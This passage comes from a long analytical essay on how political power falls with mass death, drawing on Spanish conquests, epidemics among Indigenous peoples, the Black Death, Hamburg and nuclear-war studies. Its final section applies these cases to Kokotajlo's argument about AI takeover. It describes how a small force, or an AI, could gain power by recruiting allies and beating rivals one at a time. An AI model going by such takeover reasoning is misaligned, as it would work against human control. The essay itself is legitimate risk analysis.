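| Pueblo towns, 1600–1680 | 38% | 28–43% | 0.8–1.1 |
| English armies in France, 1346 or 1347 to 1359 | 38–71% | 42–67% | 0.4–2.4 |
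| Norwegian land rents | 25% | 40–50% | 1.5–2.0 |
| Egyptian farm output, by 1500 | 33% | 50–67% | 1.6–2.7 |
| Paraguay's army, 1864–1869 | 15–17% | 31–58% | 1.5–3.5 |
| Wampanoag warriors, if 90% of the people died | at least 2% | 10% | at most 1.7 |

The Wampanoag figure is only an upper limit on the exponent. It compares the 3,000 warriors that old men remembered with the sixty men Ousamequin brought to Plymouth in 1621, and he could surely have assembled more. If only a third of his people had died, the limit would be almost 10, so it is useful only with the highest estimate of deaths.

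Taxes and settlements have low exponents, while rents, farm output and some armies have higher ones. Rents can fall steeply because land has become plentiful and tenants can bargain, even if every official is still at work. The exponent for Paraguay's army is high mostly because the country lost so many men, with only 14 to 28 percent left. Measured against the number of men, it is only 0.9 to 1.5. None of the measures therefore gives good support for an exponent of 3.

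They also give little information about a 90 percent loss. The Mexican settlements lost that large a share, but they no longer had to defend themselves. No exponent can be given for the Taíno, Aztecs, Inca, Wendat, Haudenosaunee, Catawba, Māori or Marquesans, because there is no comparable count of fighters, revenue or anything similar from before and after the loss. There is no figure for Rapa Nui either. The Hawaiian kingdom did not exist in 1778, so there is nothing to compare it with. If the Mandan's power as a separate people fell to zero, no exponent fits, because 7 percent raised to any exponent is still more than zero.

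### Deaths, speed, leaders and rivals

Political failure could depend on how many people died, how quickly they died, whether the leaders were killed or captured, or whether a rival escaped the damage. Most of the cases combine several of these factors, but comparing a few pairs of cases helps to separate them.

The Wendat and the Haudenosaunee each lost about half their people within a decade. The Wendat dispersed and the Haudenosaunee expanded, so the share of people who died cannot explain the difference. Hawaii wrote its first constitution after losing at least two-thirds of its people, while the Aztec empire fell after losing perhaps 30 percent. The number of survivors matters more clearly. With 138 people left, the Mandan could not guard a village, and they would have had the same trouble if they had always been so few.

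The effect of speed is harder to judge. The Mandan and the Catawba both lost about nine-tenths of their people, the Mandan in three months and the Catawba in 77 years. The Catawba kept a common leadership throughout, while the Mandan scattered and regrouped with the Hidatsa several years later. The Mandan may have had no time to refill posts, but the difference could also be due to numbers, since about 500 Catawba were left, more than three times as many as the Mandan, and the Catawba had absorbed refugees along the way. England lost between a third and more than half of its people in under two years and still collected its taxes, so speed seems to do little lasting damage at that level of loss. No large state in the table lost 90 percent of its people suddenly.

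France is the best case for separating the effects of losing a leader from those of mass death. The plague killed perhaps half of the French, and the government survived. It broke down after the English captured King John in 1356, although his capture barely changed the country's population or wealth. In the Americas, too, the capture of a ruler could do more harm than his death. When Moctezuma died, the Mexica already had Cuitláhuac to lead them. Atahualpa remained emperor during his eight months as a prisoner, so his generals had no clear right to replace him and good reason to obey his orders, even when they helped the Spaniards.

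An epidemic can also strike leaders first. In *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003), the historian of medicine David Jones describes a measles outbreak in Fiji in 1875. The royal family held a series of conferences to tell regional and local leaders about a treaty with Britain, and the virus spread down the political hierarchy through these meetings. A model that assumes random deaths therefore underestimates the damage to a chain of command when a disease spreads at leaders' meetings.

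The Wampanoag are the best test of what happens when a rival escapes the epidemic. The Narragansett made them submit without invading, and their leader Ousamequin survived and led them for another forty years. An unharmed neighbour can therefore take much of a people's power while that people's leadership stays in place. On the northern Plains, the Cree gained land from peoples who had lost more to smallpox. But a rival can also win without having escaped the epidemic, since the Wendat fell to an enemy that had suffered as badly as they had.

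The killing or capture of leaders best explains why a government fails within days or weeks, while an unharmed rival better explains a longer loss of territory and independence. The two causes often occur together because the rival is often the one who kills or captures the leaders. France helps separate them because the English who captured King John had been through the same plague, and so were not an unharmed rival.

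### How much of the dying was conquest

Most of the peoples who lost 90 percent of their population were fighting invaders, working for foreigners or escaping slavers at the time. The Mandan are the clearest exception. Hawaii governed itself during most of its decline, and the Wampanoag count as an exception only if the highest estimate of their deaths is right. *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi-Bacci, 2006) reports that conquerors, officials and missionaries in Spanish America mentioned disease but were convinced that the decline had several causes, including forced labour, overwork, dislocation and war.

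An invader who kills the chiefs and sends the men to the mines destroys both the government and the population. A survey that records only these two results may make it look as if the population loss caused the government to collapse, which would favour Barnett. Conquest can also bias the comparison towards Kokotajlo, because Mexican town councils under Spanish protection may have survived losses that would have ended an independent state.

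Jones objects to the common claim that Indigenous Americans died because they had "no immunity". He argues that it conflates three explanations: they lacked protective genes, they had not caught the diseases as children, and hunger and exhaustion had weakened them. The evidence for the genetic explanation is weak. Isolated Amazonian peoples, for example, have normal immune responses to measles and several vaccines.

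Growing up without exposure to a disease leaves anyone vulnerable to it later. Iceland had too few people to keep smallpox in circulation, and when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of some 50,000 Icelanders in a year. Hardship could also kill people from countries where these diseases were common. At Jamestown, the English settlement in Virginia, 80 percent of the colonists died between 1607 and 1625. The historian Karen Kupperman attributed these deaths to malnutrition, deficiency diseases and despair. Even the Mandan epidemic of 1837, the case with the least foreign interference, involved more than disease. It followed a winter of famine, and cold, wet weather had kept people inside crowded lodges.

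Jones's strongest evidence is how much the losses varied. He quotes ratios that Linda Newson compiled, from 58:1 on the Peruvian coast to 3.4:1 in the highlands. He defines them as the number of dead for each survivor, but he also equates 4:1 with 75 percent dead, which is right only if the first number is the starting population for each survivor. On that reading, the coast lost 98 percent and the highlands 71 percent. The Huamanga region of Peru lost only 20 percent between 1532 and 1570. By contrast, *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* reports that Dobyns proposed a decline of 20:1 to 25:1 for the whole hemisphere.

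Jones thinks differences this large most likely reflect social conditions. This goes a little too far, because many of the ratios vary with altitude, and warm lowlands also had more malaria and intestinal disease. His comparison of Hawaii with Samoa is better evidence, since the two peoples were similar and met similar colonisers. Hawaiians suffered more, which Stephen Kunitz linked to the way Europeans took their land.

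*Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, extends the criticism to much of North America. Decker's *Devastation beyond germs* (2017) summarises its argument that disease contributed to the decline but was not necessarily the main cause. In his chapter, Kelton argues that colonial violence and war reduced the Cherokee population more than smallpox did. Kathleen Hull, in another chapter, treats the community as a means of surviving outside colonial institutions, which fits the record of the altepeme and the Creek towns. Decker is broadly sympathetic but notes that the book relies heavily on qualitative evidence and would have benefited from including demographers and infectious disease specialists. The book is therefore better evidence that other causes mattered than of how much they mattered.

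The main reply is that epidemics also killed many people where nobody was conquering them. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, collected records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, many of them after a first peaceful contact. The median epidemic killed 18 percent of a group of 180 people within a year. The average was 25 percent, and the worst killed 97 percent. Collen, Johar and colleagues (2022), in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, accept that disease was clearly the main cause of death in some places, such as the Pacific north-west, where they cite a smallpox outbreak with a death rate of 70 percent. They add that early defenders of Indigenous rights may have played down disease in their accounts to draw attention to Spanish cruelty.

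The Amazonian records also show that survival varied widely with care, even among people with the same ancestry and the same lack of exposure. When missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a newly contacted Ache band in Paraguay in 1978, one person in 25 died. Among the Yora of Peru, dozens died within weeks after the missionaries left.

Walker and colleagues' figures suggest that disease alone seldom causes a 90 percent loss. If each epidemic kills 25 percent, it takes eight to reduce a population by 90 percent, because 0.75^8 is about 0.1. The epidemics came about seven years apart on average. After the first decade of contact, the populations they studied typically grew by nearly 4 percent a year, which adds about 32 percent in seven years, almost enough to replace the dead. Smallpox is deadlier than the measles, influenza and malaria that dominate these records, and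 twentieth-century medicine helped some groups recover. Still, a 90 percent decline usually requires something that also prevents recovery, such as forced labour, displacement or constant war.

This means that the 90 percent figure in the dispute between Barnett and Kokotajlo is partly a result of conquest. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan after Cortés's retreat, more than half a year before the siege. Jones wrongly places the outbreak during the siege and suggests that the city might have coped better if it had come after the retreat.

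### When political failure comes first

Sometimes people leave or die because a government has failed. A historian who knows only that a state collapsed and its population shrank could easily mistake the population loss for the cause of the collapse.

The Classic Maya of the lowlands of Guatemala, Mexico and their neighbours lived in rival city-states under divine kings. Some estimates put the population loss in the central lowlands close to 90 percent. According to an essay in Aeon, the decline lasted from about 750 to 1050, death rates rose by 10 to 15 percent, and some cities emptied while other areas flourished. If births and deaths had both been 40 per 1,000 people a year, and deaths rose to between 44 and 46 while births stayed the same, the population would fall by 70 to 84 percent in 300 years, even without a great epidemic. Many people probably also moved away.

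At Copán, in what is now Honduras, the dynasty seems to have fallen before most of its subjects died or left. The last royal monument dates from 822 and is unfinished. David Webster and AnnCorinne Freter used the ages of obsidian tools to argue that farmers stayed in the valley for centuries afterwards, in slowly falling numbers. Other archaeologists distrust the dating method and think the valley emptied faster. If Webster and Freter are right, the loss of people cannot have caused the fall of the dynasty, although war, drought and exhausted soil may have contributed to both.

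The city of Rome shrank by 97 percent, from about a million people to about 30,000, according to *The rewards of ruin* by the collapse researcher Luke Kemp. At its height the city was far too large to live on local food, so the state shipped in grain and gave much of it away. The western empire lost Carthage and the richest of its African grain lands to the Vandals in 439. Much of Rome's population left once the free grain stopped. Sackings and disease drove out or killed others, but the city's size had depended on the empire's ability to collect and move food.

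Much of Rome's 97 percent loss resulted from the empire's failure, so Rome is weaker evidence for Barnett than it would appear in a table of losses and outcomes. Kemp adds that ancient population figures rarely separate the dead from those who moved. In Syria's recent civil war, about 656,500 people may have died while some 14 million were displaced, roughly twenty for every death.

The same problem affects some of the main cases. Most of the deaths in Mexico and Peru came after the empires had fallen, and many Wendat starved after they had abandoned their towns. The order is clearer for the Wampanoag, the Mandan and the countries struck by the Black Death, where people died first and any political effects came later.

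### Dropping the weakest cases

The Taíno, the Inca before 1532, the Wampanoag and the Marquesans have the least reliable population figures. Dropping them removes two examples of what happens when invaders seize or kill rulers, and the best example of a rival that escaped an epidemic. The Aztecs and France still support the pattern for leaders. The Mandan and the northern Plains still show the effect of unequal losses, though less clearly, because the Sioux and the Cree also caught smallpox.

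The exponents for Egypt and Norway depend on the weakest records. Without them, the only exponents above 2 are those for Paraguay's army and for one of the two comparisons for England's army, and the sex ratio explains most of Paraguay's. The Mexican settlements have the lowest exponent of any case with a loss near 90 percent, but it depends on incomplete lists and on Spanish protection. Dropping that case too would leave no reliable exponent for a loss of that size.

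A stricter check keeps only the peoples who governed themselves during most of a well-documented population loss of around 90 percent. That leaves the Mandan, Hawaii and possibly the Catawba, although the Catawba suffered decades of slave raids and war. The Mandan and Hawaii differ in speed of loss, size and the strength of their neighbours, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences mattered most. The Mandan are Barnett's best example of a people whose separate government ended because of the deaths themselves, and Hawaii is the only independent state in the table that lost 90 percent of its people.

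## Would an industrial society respond differently?

No industrial society has lost 90 percent of its people. The Mandan, the Hawaiians and most others who came near that figure grew their own food, so survivors with a field and some seed could feed themselves even if their chief had died. In a modern city, the food supply depends on fuel, electricity, lorry drivers and a working payment system. Poland lost nearly one person in five during the Second World War, one of the heaviest national losses of the industrial age, but most Poles still lived by farming.

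American planners needed an answer in the 1950s, when hydrogen bombs made far larger losses possible. Jack Hirshleifer looked for one in history. He was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force.

### A hundred bombed cities

Hirshleifer (1955), in *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster*, imagined hydrogen bombs falling on the hundred largest American cities within a short period. He expected the survivors to stay organised, because even the Black Death, when fear of infection drove people apart, had not broken society into isolated individuals. He took the danger of armed bands fighting over supplies more seriously, since something like this had happened in the Russian civil war. But he thought officials would usually defeat the bands, because the officials would have legitimacy and at least part of a national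 organisation.

Much of the paper is about property, which Hirshleifer thought could spread the damage far beyond the bombed areas. A firm in an untouched town might find that its customers could not pay, its bank had lost its records and its insurer was ruined. It would still owe its own debts, because a dead creditor's heirs could claim them. Hirshleifer expected bankruptcies across the economy without emergency measures such as a freeze on debts. Power could therefore fall faster than population even if every surviving official did his job.

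He concluded that the legitimate government would probably keep control, perhaps with a period of martial law. He called this conjecture and admitted that similar reasoning might have ruled out the victories of Lenin and Hitler.

The hundred cities held 29 percent of the American population in 1950. Even if everyone in them had died, the loss before fallout would have been close to the middle estimate for Mexico in 1520. Hirshleifer mentioned a heavier attack, with thousands of bombs, only in a footnote. He wrote that studying its aftermath might be of little interest because so few people would survive. He therefore set aside the case that Barnett and Kokotajlo later argued about.

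In 1963 the economist Jack Hirshleifer completed a survey of historical disasters for the Air Force. According to the Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?*, his cases included revolutionary Russia, Germany after 1945 and bombed cities, and his measures included factory output, harvests and food rations. He found "an extraordinary resiliency of human populations and social structures", but said that nobody could rule out a breakdown caused by nuclear war.

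He studied the Black Death, which had a much higher death rate, in *Disaster and Recovery* (1966). He found some disorder at first, such as flight from the cities, and then a rapid recovery within a decade. Western Europe's economy grew more slowly or shrank over the following century, but wars, further outbreaks of plague and perhaps a changing climate make it hard to say how much the first epidemic contributed. He also distrusted the most dramatic reports, warning that chroniclers tend to record the extreme and unusual rather than the typical (quoted in DBx, 2021, *Quotation of the Day*).

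Hirshleifer concluded that history does not show social collapse to be "a necessary consequence of massive disaster". This is a modest claim, because one society that recovered is enough to establish it. Collapse could still be the usual result, or a certain one above some higher level of loss. He also warned that one could hardly draw direct conclusions about nuclear war from the fourteenth century.

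### Destroyed buildings and broken exchange

A more useful result of this work is Hirshleifer's distinction between destroyed resources and broken institutions, meaning the rules and habits that let people own things, trade and trust money. He noted in the 1963 survey, in a passage reprinted in another *Quotation of the Day*, that an economy can collapse without any visible destruction. Hamburg is an example of destroyed resources, and Russia of broken institutions.

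Allied fire-bomb raids in July and August 1943 destroyed about half of Hamburg's buildings but killed 40,000 people, less than 3 percent of those at risk. About half the survivors left. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate within days, and the central bank reopened on the seventh day. Within a few months the city had regained 80 percent of its former productivity, according to Hirshleifer's Econlib article. Some 500,000 people had moved away for good, so perhaps 60 to 65 percent of the population remained. If the 80 percent refers to total output, the scaling exponent of output with population is about 0.5.

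In Russia, people stopped exchanging goods. Between 1917 and 1921, under war communism, the Bolsheviks took over most of industry, seized farmers' surplus food and banned private trade. Farmers who could not sell a surplus had little reason to grow one. By 1920 industrial output had fallen to 20 percent of its 1913 level, and the harvest to 54 percent of its pre-war average. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people, many of whom went to the countryside to find food.

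Russia as a whole had lost perhaps a tenth of its population. Comparing that loss with the fall in industrial output gives an exponent of about 15, far above that of any historical case with usable counts. The exponent is high because war and policy had broken the exchange of food for manufactured goods, and the loss of people explains little of the fall in output.

In March 1921 the government replaced the seizures with a proportional tax and legalised private trade again. Industrial output rose 75 percent between 1920 and 1923, which the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a boom, but it was still only about 36 percent of its 1913 level. The civil war was also ending, so the new policy doesn't account for all of the growth. Hirshleifer's best evidence against war communism is that the economy got worse after the Bolsheviks had won the war and turned to closing the remaining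 private businesses.

The Bolshevik state became more powerful during these years. It raised an army of several million men and defeated its rivals while its factories produced a fifth of what they had made before the war. Those rivals were fighting in the same ruined economy, so part of the economic collapse hit them too. A state's output can therefore fall steeply without an equally steep loss of power.

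West Germany offers clearer evidence about institutions, because hardly anything physical changed when its economy revived. The wartime government had printed money while holding prices down, and the occupying powers kept the price controls after 1945. Farmers would not sell food for money that bought almost nothing, so townspeople travelled to the countryside to barter furniture and clothes for potatoes. On 20 June 1948 the western occupiers introduced a new currency and cut the money supply by 93 percent, and the economic official Ludwig Erhard began lifting controls. Goods were back in the shops the next day. They must already have been in storage, so their reappearance exaggerates how quickly production recovered, but output did then rise.

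### Why Hamburg is a poor guide to a 90 percent loss

Hamburg lost half its buildings, but nearly all its people survived. An epidemic that killed 90 percent of a population would leave the buildings intact. Skilled people can repair a burnt workshop in a few months, but training a new engineer takes years and depends on teachers who may be dead.

The rest of Germany also took in Hamburg's refugees and ran the railways that supplied the city. Hirshleifer distinguished community-wide disasters, in which a larger society can help, from society-wide ones, which threaten that larger society itself. Community-wide disasters such as tornadoes, floods and bombing raids are common enough to generalise from. Society-wide disasters are rarer, and none of his industrial examples came close to a 90 percent loss of life.

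The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) treats a single detonation, a regional war with 150 warheads, and exchanges of 400 and 2,000 warheads as different in kind. If the effects also differ in kind, a trend drawn from small cases will not predict large ones. A study of industrial damage in nuclear war gives an example of such a trend failing badly.

*Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimates how far industrial output would fall after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. As *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) explains, the study used cases and modelling studies, from hurricanes to the Second World War, to compare the share of industry put out of action with the fall in output that followed. Using plausible target lists, it estimated that the war would destroy about 3 percent of the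 world's industrial capacity and reduce output by 24 percent.

These figures give an exponent of about 9, measured against capacity instead of population. If the same exponent held after a 90 percent loss of capacity, only a billionth of the world's output would remain, which is implausible because a single small factory makes more than that. The estimate of 24 percent may still be right for a loss of 3 percent, although it assumes that past disasters are a fair guide to a nuclear war and leaves out any change in climate. But small disasters can't show whether an industrial society that lost nine-tenths of its people would be as fragile as this exponent implies or as resilient as Hamburg.

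### Systems that depend on one another

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson explains why output might fall so steeply. He defines social collapse as a loss of productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it, which is close to saying that the exponent is above 1. A modern society needs constant supplies from specialised systems, and he lists ten, including electricity, water, food, transport, communication and sewage. If one fails for long enough, it can bring down the others.

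Suppose a factory needs all ten systems to run, and each works on 90 percent of days, independently of the rest. All ten will work on only about 35 percent of days (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If each works on half of days, the factory can run about one day in a thousand. If each system's working days fell in proportion to population, the exponent for the factory's working days would be 10.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that the survivors try to keep everything running everywhere. They could instead close nine power stations and send the remaining staff to the tenth, much as the survivors of a broken hierarchy can regroup into a smaller one. A United States that lost 90 percent of its people would still have about 34 million, not far short of the population of Canada. If they gathered in a few regions with working power stations, farmland and ports, they might avoid much of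 the disproportionate loss.

They would have to do it quickly, though, and Canada buys many of its machines, medicines and computer chips from abroad. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Nuclear Effects* (2025) counts around 50 trade agreements worldwide in the 1950s and nearly 400 by the 2020s. Many factories hold less than a month's supply of critical parts. When floods closed factories in Thailand in 2011, the shortage of hard drives and other components stopped production on several continents. The economy of Hirshleifer's hundred bombed cities made far more of what it needed at home.

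Food depends on trade too. In *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled a nuclear war whose smoke blocks sunlight, and found that many countries would lose 50 to 100 percent of their food imports. A 2022 study by Hochman and colleagues, which Jehn summarises, simulated a war between India and Pakistan, but left out bomb damage and assumed that trade would continue as usual. Under those assumptions, the world's supply of calories fell by only 10 to 12 percent and prices rose briefly.

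Jehn points out that economic models usually treat population as fixed from the start, so they can estimate how a failed harvest affects prices, but not what happens when most of the farmers, buyers and lorry drivers are dead. They also tend to assume that people's expectations do not change. Hanson thinks expectations are a large part of the danger. A judge who fears for his life may take a bribe he would normally refuse. Others then expect thieves to go unpunished, so they stop investing in anything a thief could take.

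His statistical evidence for disproportionate damage is weaker. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event larger than *s* is roughly proportional to *s* to the power −α, so a lower α means very large events are relatively more common. For earthquakes, he reports an α of 1 for energy released but 0.41 for deaths. If deaths depended only on energy, an earthquake with ten times the energy would kill about 275 times as many people (10^(1/0.41)). Hanson says this may reflect social collapse but need not. A larger earthquake also shakes a wider area and is more likely to reach a big city, which could produce the same pattern.

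### What the survivors would still have

An industrial state has some advantages that the Inca empire lacked, including a long legal line of succession. The Inca fell into a civil war after losing an emperor and one chosen heir. American law in 1955 named thirteen officials, from the vice-president down to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who could take over if the president died. If each had a 90 percent chance of dying, independently of the others, the chance that all thirteen would die would be about 25 percent. The list now has eighteen offices, which reduces the chance to 15 percent.

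The deaths might not be independent, since a single bomb on Washington could kill everyone on the list. Hirshleifer also worried that it might take some time to learn who was still alive, and that rival authorities could clash in the meantime. A list is therefore much more useful if the survivors can communicate. Radio and satellite phones would help them regroup far faster than messengers on foot, but only while they had electricity and people to maintain the equipment.

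Written records help new officials collect taxes and settle ownership without having known their predecessors. Hirshleifer thought bombing would destroy many of these records along with the cities that held them. An epidemic would leave them intact, and governments can now keep copies in many places. But the copies are of little use if nobody can open them or if the banks through which people pay their taxes have closed, whereas an English villager in 1349 could hand coins to a tax collector.

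Libraries and manuals should also make it easier to recover lost skills. Rapa Nui lost its script when the people who could read it disappeared, whereas a survivor with a textbook can learn to repair a generator. Hanson doubts that this would help very small groups much, because they would have little use for most modern knowledge. A hundred people could not make a computer chip even with perfect instructions. But this objection hardly applies to a large country that still has tens of millions of people after losing nine-tenths of its population.

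### Surviving, recovering and keeping power

Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, considered population losses of the size discussed here, but her question was whether humanity would survive. She defined civilisational collapse as the failure of almost all the world's critical systems, including government, food, water and power, for more than six months.

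In Rodriguez's first case, half the world's people die but roads, buildings and power lines are undamaged. One expert told her that some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40 percent of people die or stop working, but she could not find a written source for this. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilisation, and several researchers at Princeton thought that losing half the population or less could bring civilisation down. Most of the experts she consulted thought that critical systems might fail for a time in some regions, but that it was exceedingly unlikely that all of them would fail everywhere. Rodriguez agreed, because four billion people would still be alive to run them. Her judgement is reasonable, but it is based on conversations and general reasoning, since no such event has happened.

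Her second case combines a 90 percent loss with damaged infrastructure and severe cooling. She thought extinction very unlikely even then. She guessed that anywhere from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of the 800 million initial survivors could live on stored food while they learned to farm and fish without modern supplies. She called the time such stores would last the grace period, and expected it to be between one and ten years if the infrastructure was intact. Between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many of them already have the skills.

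She also used a simple calculation to show how hard it would be to kill everyone. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. Scattering protects humanity because a drought or an outbreak in one place leaves the other groups unharmed. But it would be a disaster for a government, since 800 groups that cannot reach one another pay no common tax and obey no common ruler. A coordination collapse as bad as Barnett feared could therefore happen without any serious risk of extinction.

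Hanson is gloomier about the aftermath. In his main example, one in fifty survivors of the initial disruption also survives the social collapse that follows. If 10 percent survived the disruption, 0.2 percent of the original population would be left. This ratio is an assumption based on a curve Hanson calls speculative, so it can't serve as evidence for Barnett. Hanson is mainly interested in whether at least a hundred people would remain close together. If they did, he thinks their descendants could return to modern levels of population and productivity within twenty thousand years.

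In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp argues that many early states lived by taking grain and labour from their subjects, who often became healthier once the state was gone. Their health could also have improved because less crowding meant less disease, so it is uncertain evidence that the state had been the problem. But how people fare is a separate question from how much power their government keeps, because a farmer who no longer pays tax can be better off even though his former rulers have lost all their power.

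Kemp expects a modern collapse to be harsher than past ones. People who depend on a worldwide network of suppliers cannot easily go back to a simpler economy, and weapons are far deadlier than they once were. In recent decades, failed states have usually had working neighbours to trade with and to help restore order, just as Hamburg had the rest of Germany. A shock that struck every country at once would remove that help. Kemp also argues that inequality and corruption weaken states long before the final shock, so the size of the population loss alone would be a poor predictor of the outcome.

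None of these arguments gives an exponent for power. Recovery within ten years would be a remarkable success by Hanson's standard, but it might come too late against an enemy that attacked in the first month. Rodriguez and Hanson were also thinking mainly of catastrophes that strike the whole world. Their scenarios include no opponent, human or AI, that was still functioning, as the immune Spaniards were.

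## What the record implies for arguments about AI takeover

Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors because he thought people overestimated how powerful an AI would have to be to take over the world. He attributed the view he opposed to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, researchers who write about the future of AI. By his own summary, in a comment under the post, the view is that one entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined, so it must either start out as strong as a major country or grow much faster than everyone else for a while.

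In a later review of his post, Kokotajlo described a related argument that he thought was mistaken: an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any person to take over the world, because China is far more capable than the most capable person and still can't do it. He thought this mistake affected people's estimates of the danger, and pointed to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. By Kokotajlo's summary, the report gave only a 40 percent chance that an AI would take over the world once it had escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

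The conquistadors seem to refute the view because Cortés and Pizarro each began with a few hundred men and ended up controlling an empire's capital. In a June 2020 talk, published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explained their success by describing military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. In his account, a conqueror has to look like a better choice than rival rulers and beat them in battle, but he can take them on one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next fight.

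Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a small force is worth 5,000 ordinary soldiers, beats any weaker opponent without loss, and recruits half of each beaten army. If each opponent is only slightly weaker, the force grows by about half each time and is worth about 57,000 soldiers after six victories. By then it has beaten about 104,000 soldiers in total, although a single army of 10,000 could have stopped it at the start. How a region is divided can therefore matter more than how many people live there.

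In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo said he would have expected the Spaniards' equipment to let them beat a force about ten times their size, yet they beat empires 10,000 times their size. Another participant doubted that any such multiple was meaningful. The richest people have vastly more money than the average person without being vastly cleverer or luckier, because a moderate advantage can keep growing until it reaches the limits of the market. Kokotajlo agreed and dropped the idea of a multiple. The same objection undermines his 90 percent argument, which multiplies 10,000 by 0.1 as if a conqueror's advantage set a maximum size for the region he could take.

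Distance, differences of language and disputed successions have so far stopped every empire from conquering the whole world, even if each conquest makes the next one easier. An AI that communicates instantly and does not die of old age might escape some of these limits.

Kokotajlo's posts still influence writing about AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with colleagues in April 2025, links to the original. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) cites the posts as an alternative to forecasting AI with economic models. The essay argues that economists usually study small changes, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a tyrant who occasionally executes people for disloyalty can make the rest punish dissidents to prove their own loyalty. This is probably the strongest recent case for Kokotajlo's approach, because it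 explains how a little force can control many people. But the essay grants that economic thinkers correctly predicted how AI would spread through society and how much money would go into it.

### Which steps depend on the exponent

The table sets out the argument from the conquests to AI and marks where the scaling exponent matters.

| Step | Depends on the exponent? | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
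| A few hundred Spaniards took over empires of millions | no | they did it with very large numbers of local allies |
| Their lead in technology and experience was moderate | no | disputed, especially for horses and steel |
| Disease cut the empires' strength by at most 90 percent | yes | probable, since half the people or fewer had died |
| The disorder they exploited is common without epidemics | partly | true of the grievances in Mexico, less certain for Peru's civil war |
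| An AI could have a similar lead over people | no | history can't settle this |

The fourth step depends partly on the exponent, because a high exponent would mean that epidemics cause unusually severe disorder, which ordinary wars might not match.

Only the third step depends on it directly, and the timing of the deaths makes even that step less sensitive to it. With 30 percent mortality, the middle figure for Mexico, Kokotajlo's ratio of 10,000 to 1 falls to 7,000 to 1 if the exponent is 1 and 3,430 to 1 if it is 3. These differ by a factor of about two, but after a 90 percent loss they would differ by a factor of 100.

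The date of the first epidemic matters more. In Mexico, the epidemic gave Cortés time to recover from his defeat, and in Peru, one may have set off the civil war by killing an emperor and his heir. An exponent relating power to total population would miss both effects.

The usual ratios of Spaniards to local people leave out the Spaniards' allies. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) gives about 400 Spaniards against 6 million people in Mexico, or 15,000 to 1, and about 180 against perhaps 10 million in Peru, or 56,000 to 1. These ratios also compare soldiers with whole populations, including children. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés's coalition may have been as large as the army defending the city. The case is therefore compatible with the view that a conqueror needs more power than his opponents, because by 1521 the coalition probably had more. A narrower version of Kokotajlo's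 point still holds, which is that the Spaniards did not have to bring most of that power with them.

### Kokotajlo's predictions

When Kokotajlo wrote the post, he had read only Wikipedia articles about the conquests. In May 2020 he published a list of predictions and then read the nineteenth-century American historian William Prescott's histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. The table gives his main predictions and how he later scored them.

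| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed similar numbers of Cortés's allies and enemies, within a factor of ten | 80 percent | yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without disease | 80 percent | yes, possibly more than 50 percent |
| Some evidence shows disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60 percent | between unclear and no |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80 percent | yes |
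| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65 percent | unclear |
| Armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20 percent | no, horses mattered most |
| Disease mattered in Peru mainly by reducing the number of troops and starting a civil war | 70 percent | yes |
| Pizarro's strategy drew on Cortés's experience | 90 percent | yes |
| The Inca knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs | 50 percent | yes |

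Kokotajlo published his predictions in advance, which made it harder for him to reinterpret what he read as support for his view, and he recorded the ones he got wrong. But he also chose the source and judged the results himself, and one commenter noted that his criteria were vague. The most important prediction, about Cortés's chances without disease, concerns something that never happened, so it can't be confirmed from a history book. A 10 percent chance is also low enough that Barnett could accept it and still think disease decided the war.

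Kokotajlo scored that prediction as correct mainly because he believed Cortés had ruled all of Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. That claim comes from Cortés's own account of holding Moctezuma prisoner, which Matthew Restall doubts. If Moctezuma was still in charge during those months, Cortés was only a guest in the city.

Another commenter objected that a book from that period was a poor guide to what happened. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, supports this objection. In the tradition that followed Prescott, brave and technologically advanced European men drive the story, while Indigenous people appear as enemies or victims. From the 1970s historians relied much more on records in Indigenous languages, which show other sides of the conquest. Kokotajlo replied that the modern books the commenter recommended were arguably more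 tendentious, because Prescott was mainly trying to recount events. The commenter answered that any account involves choosing which events to include. That is a serious problem here because a history with little about the allies will make Spanish skill and equipment look more important than they were.

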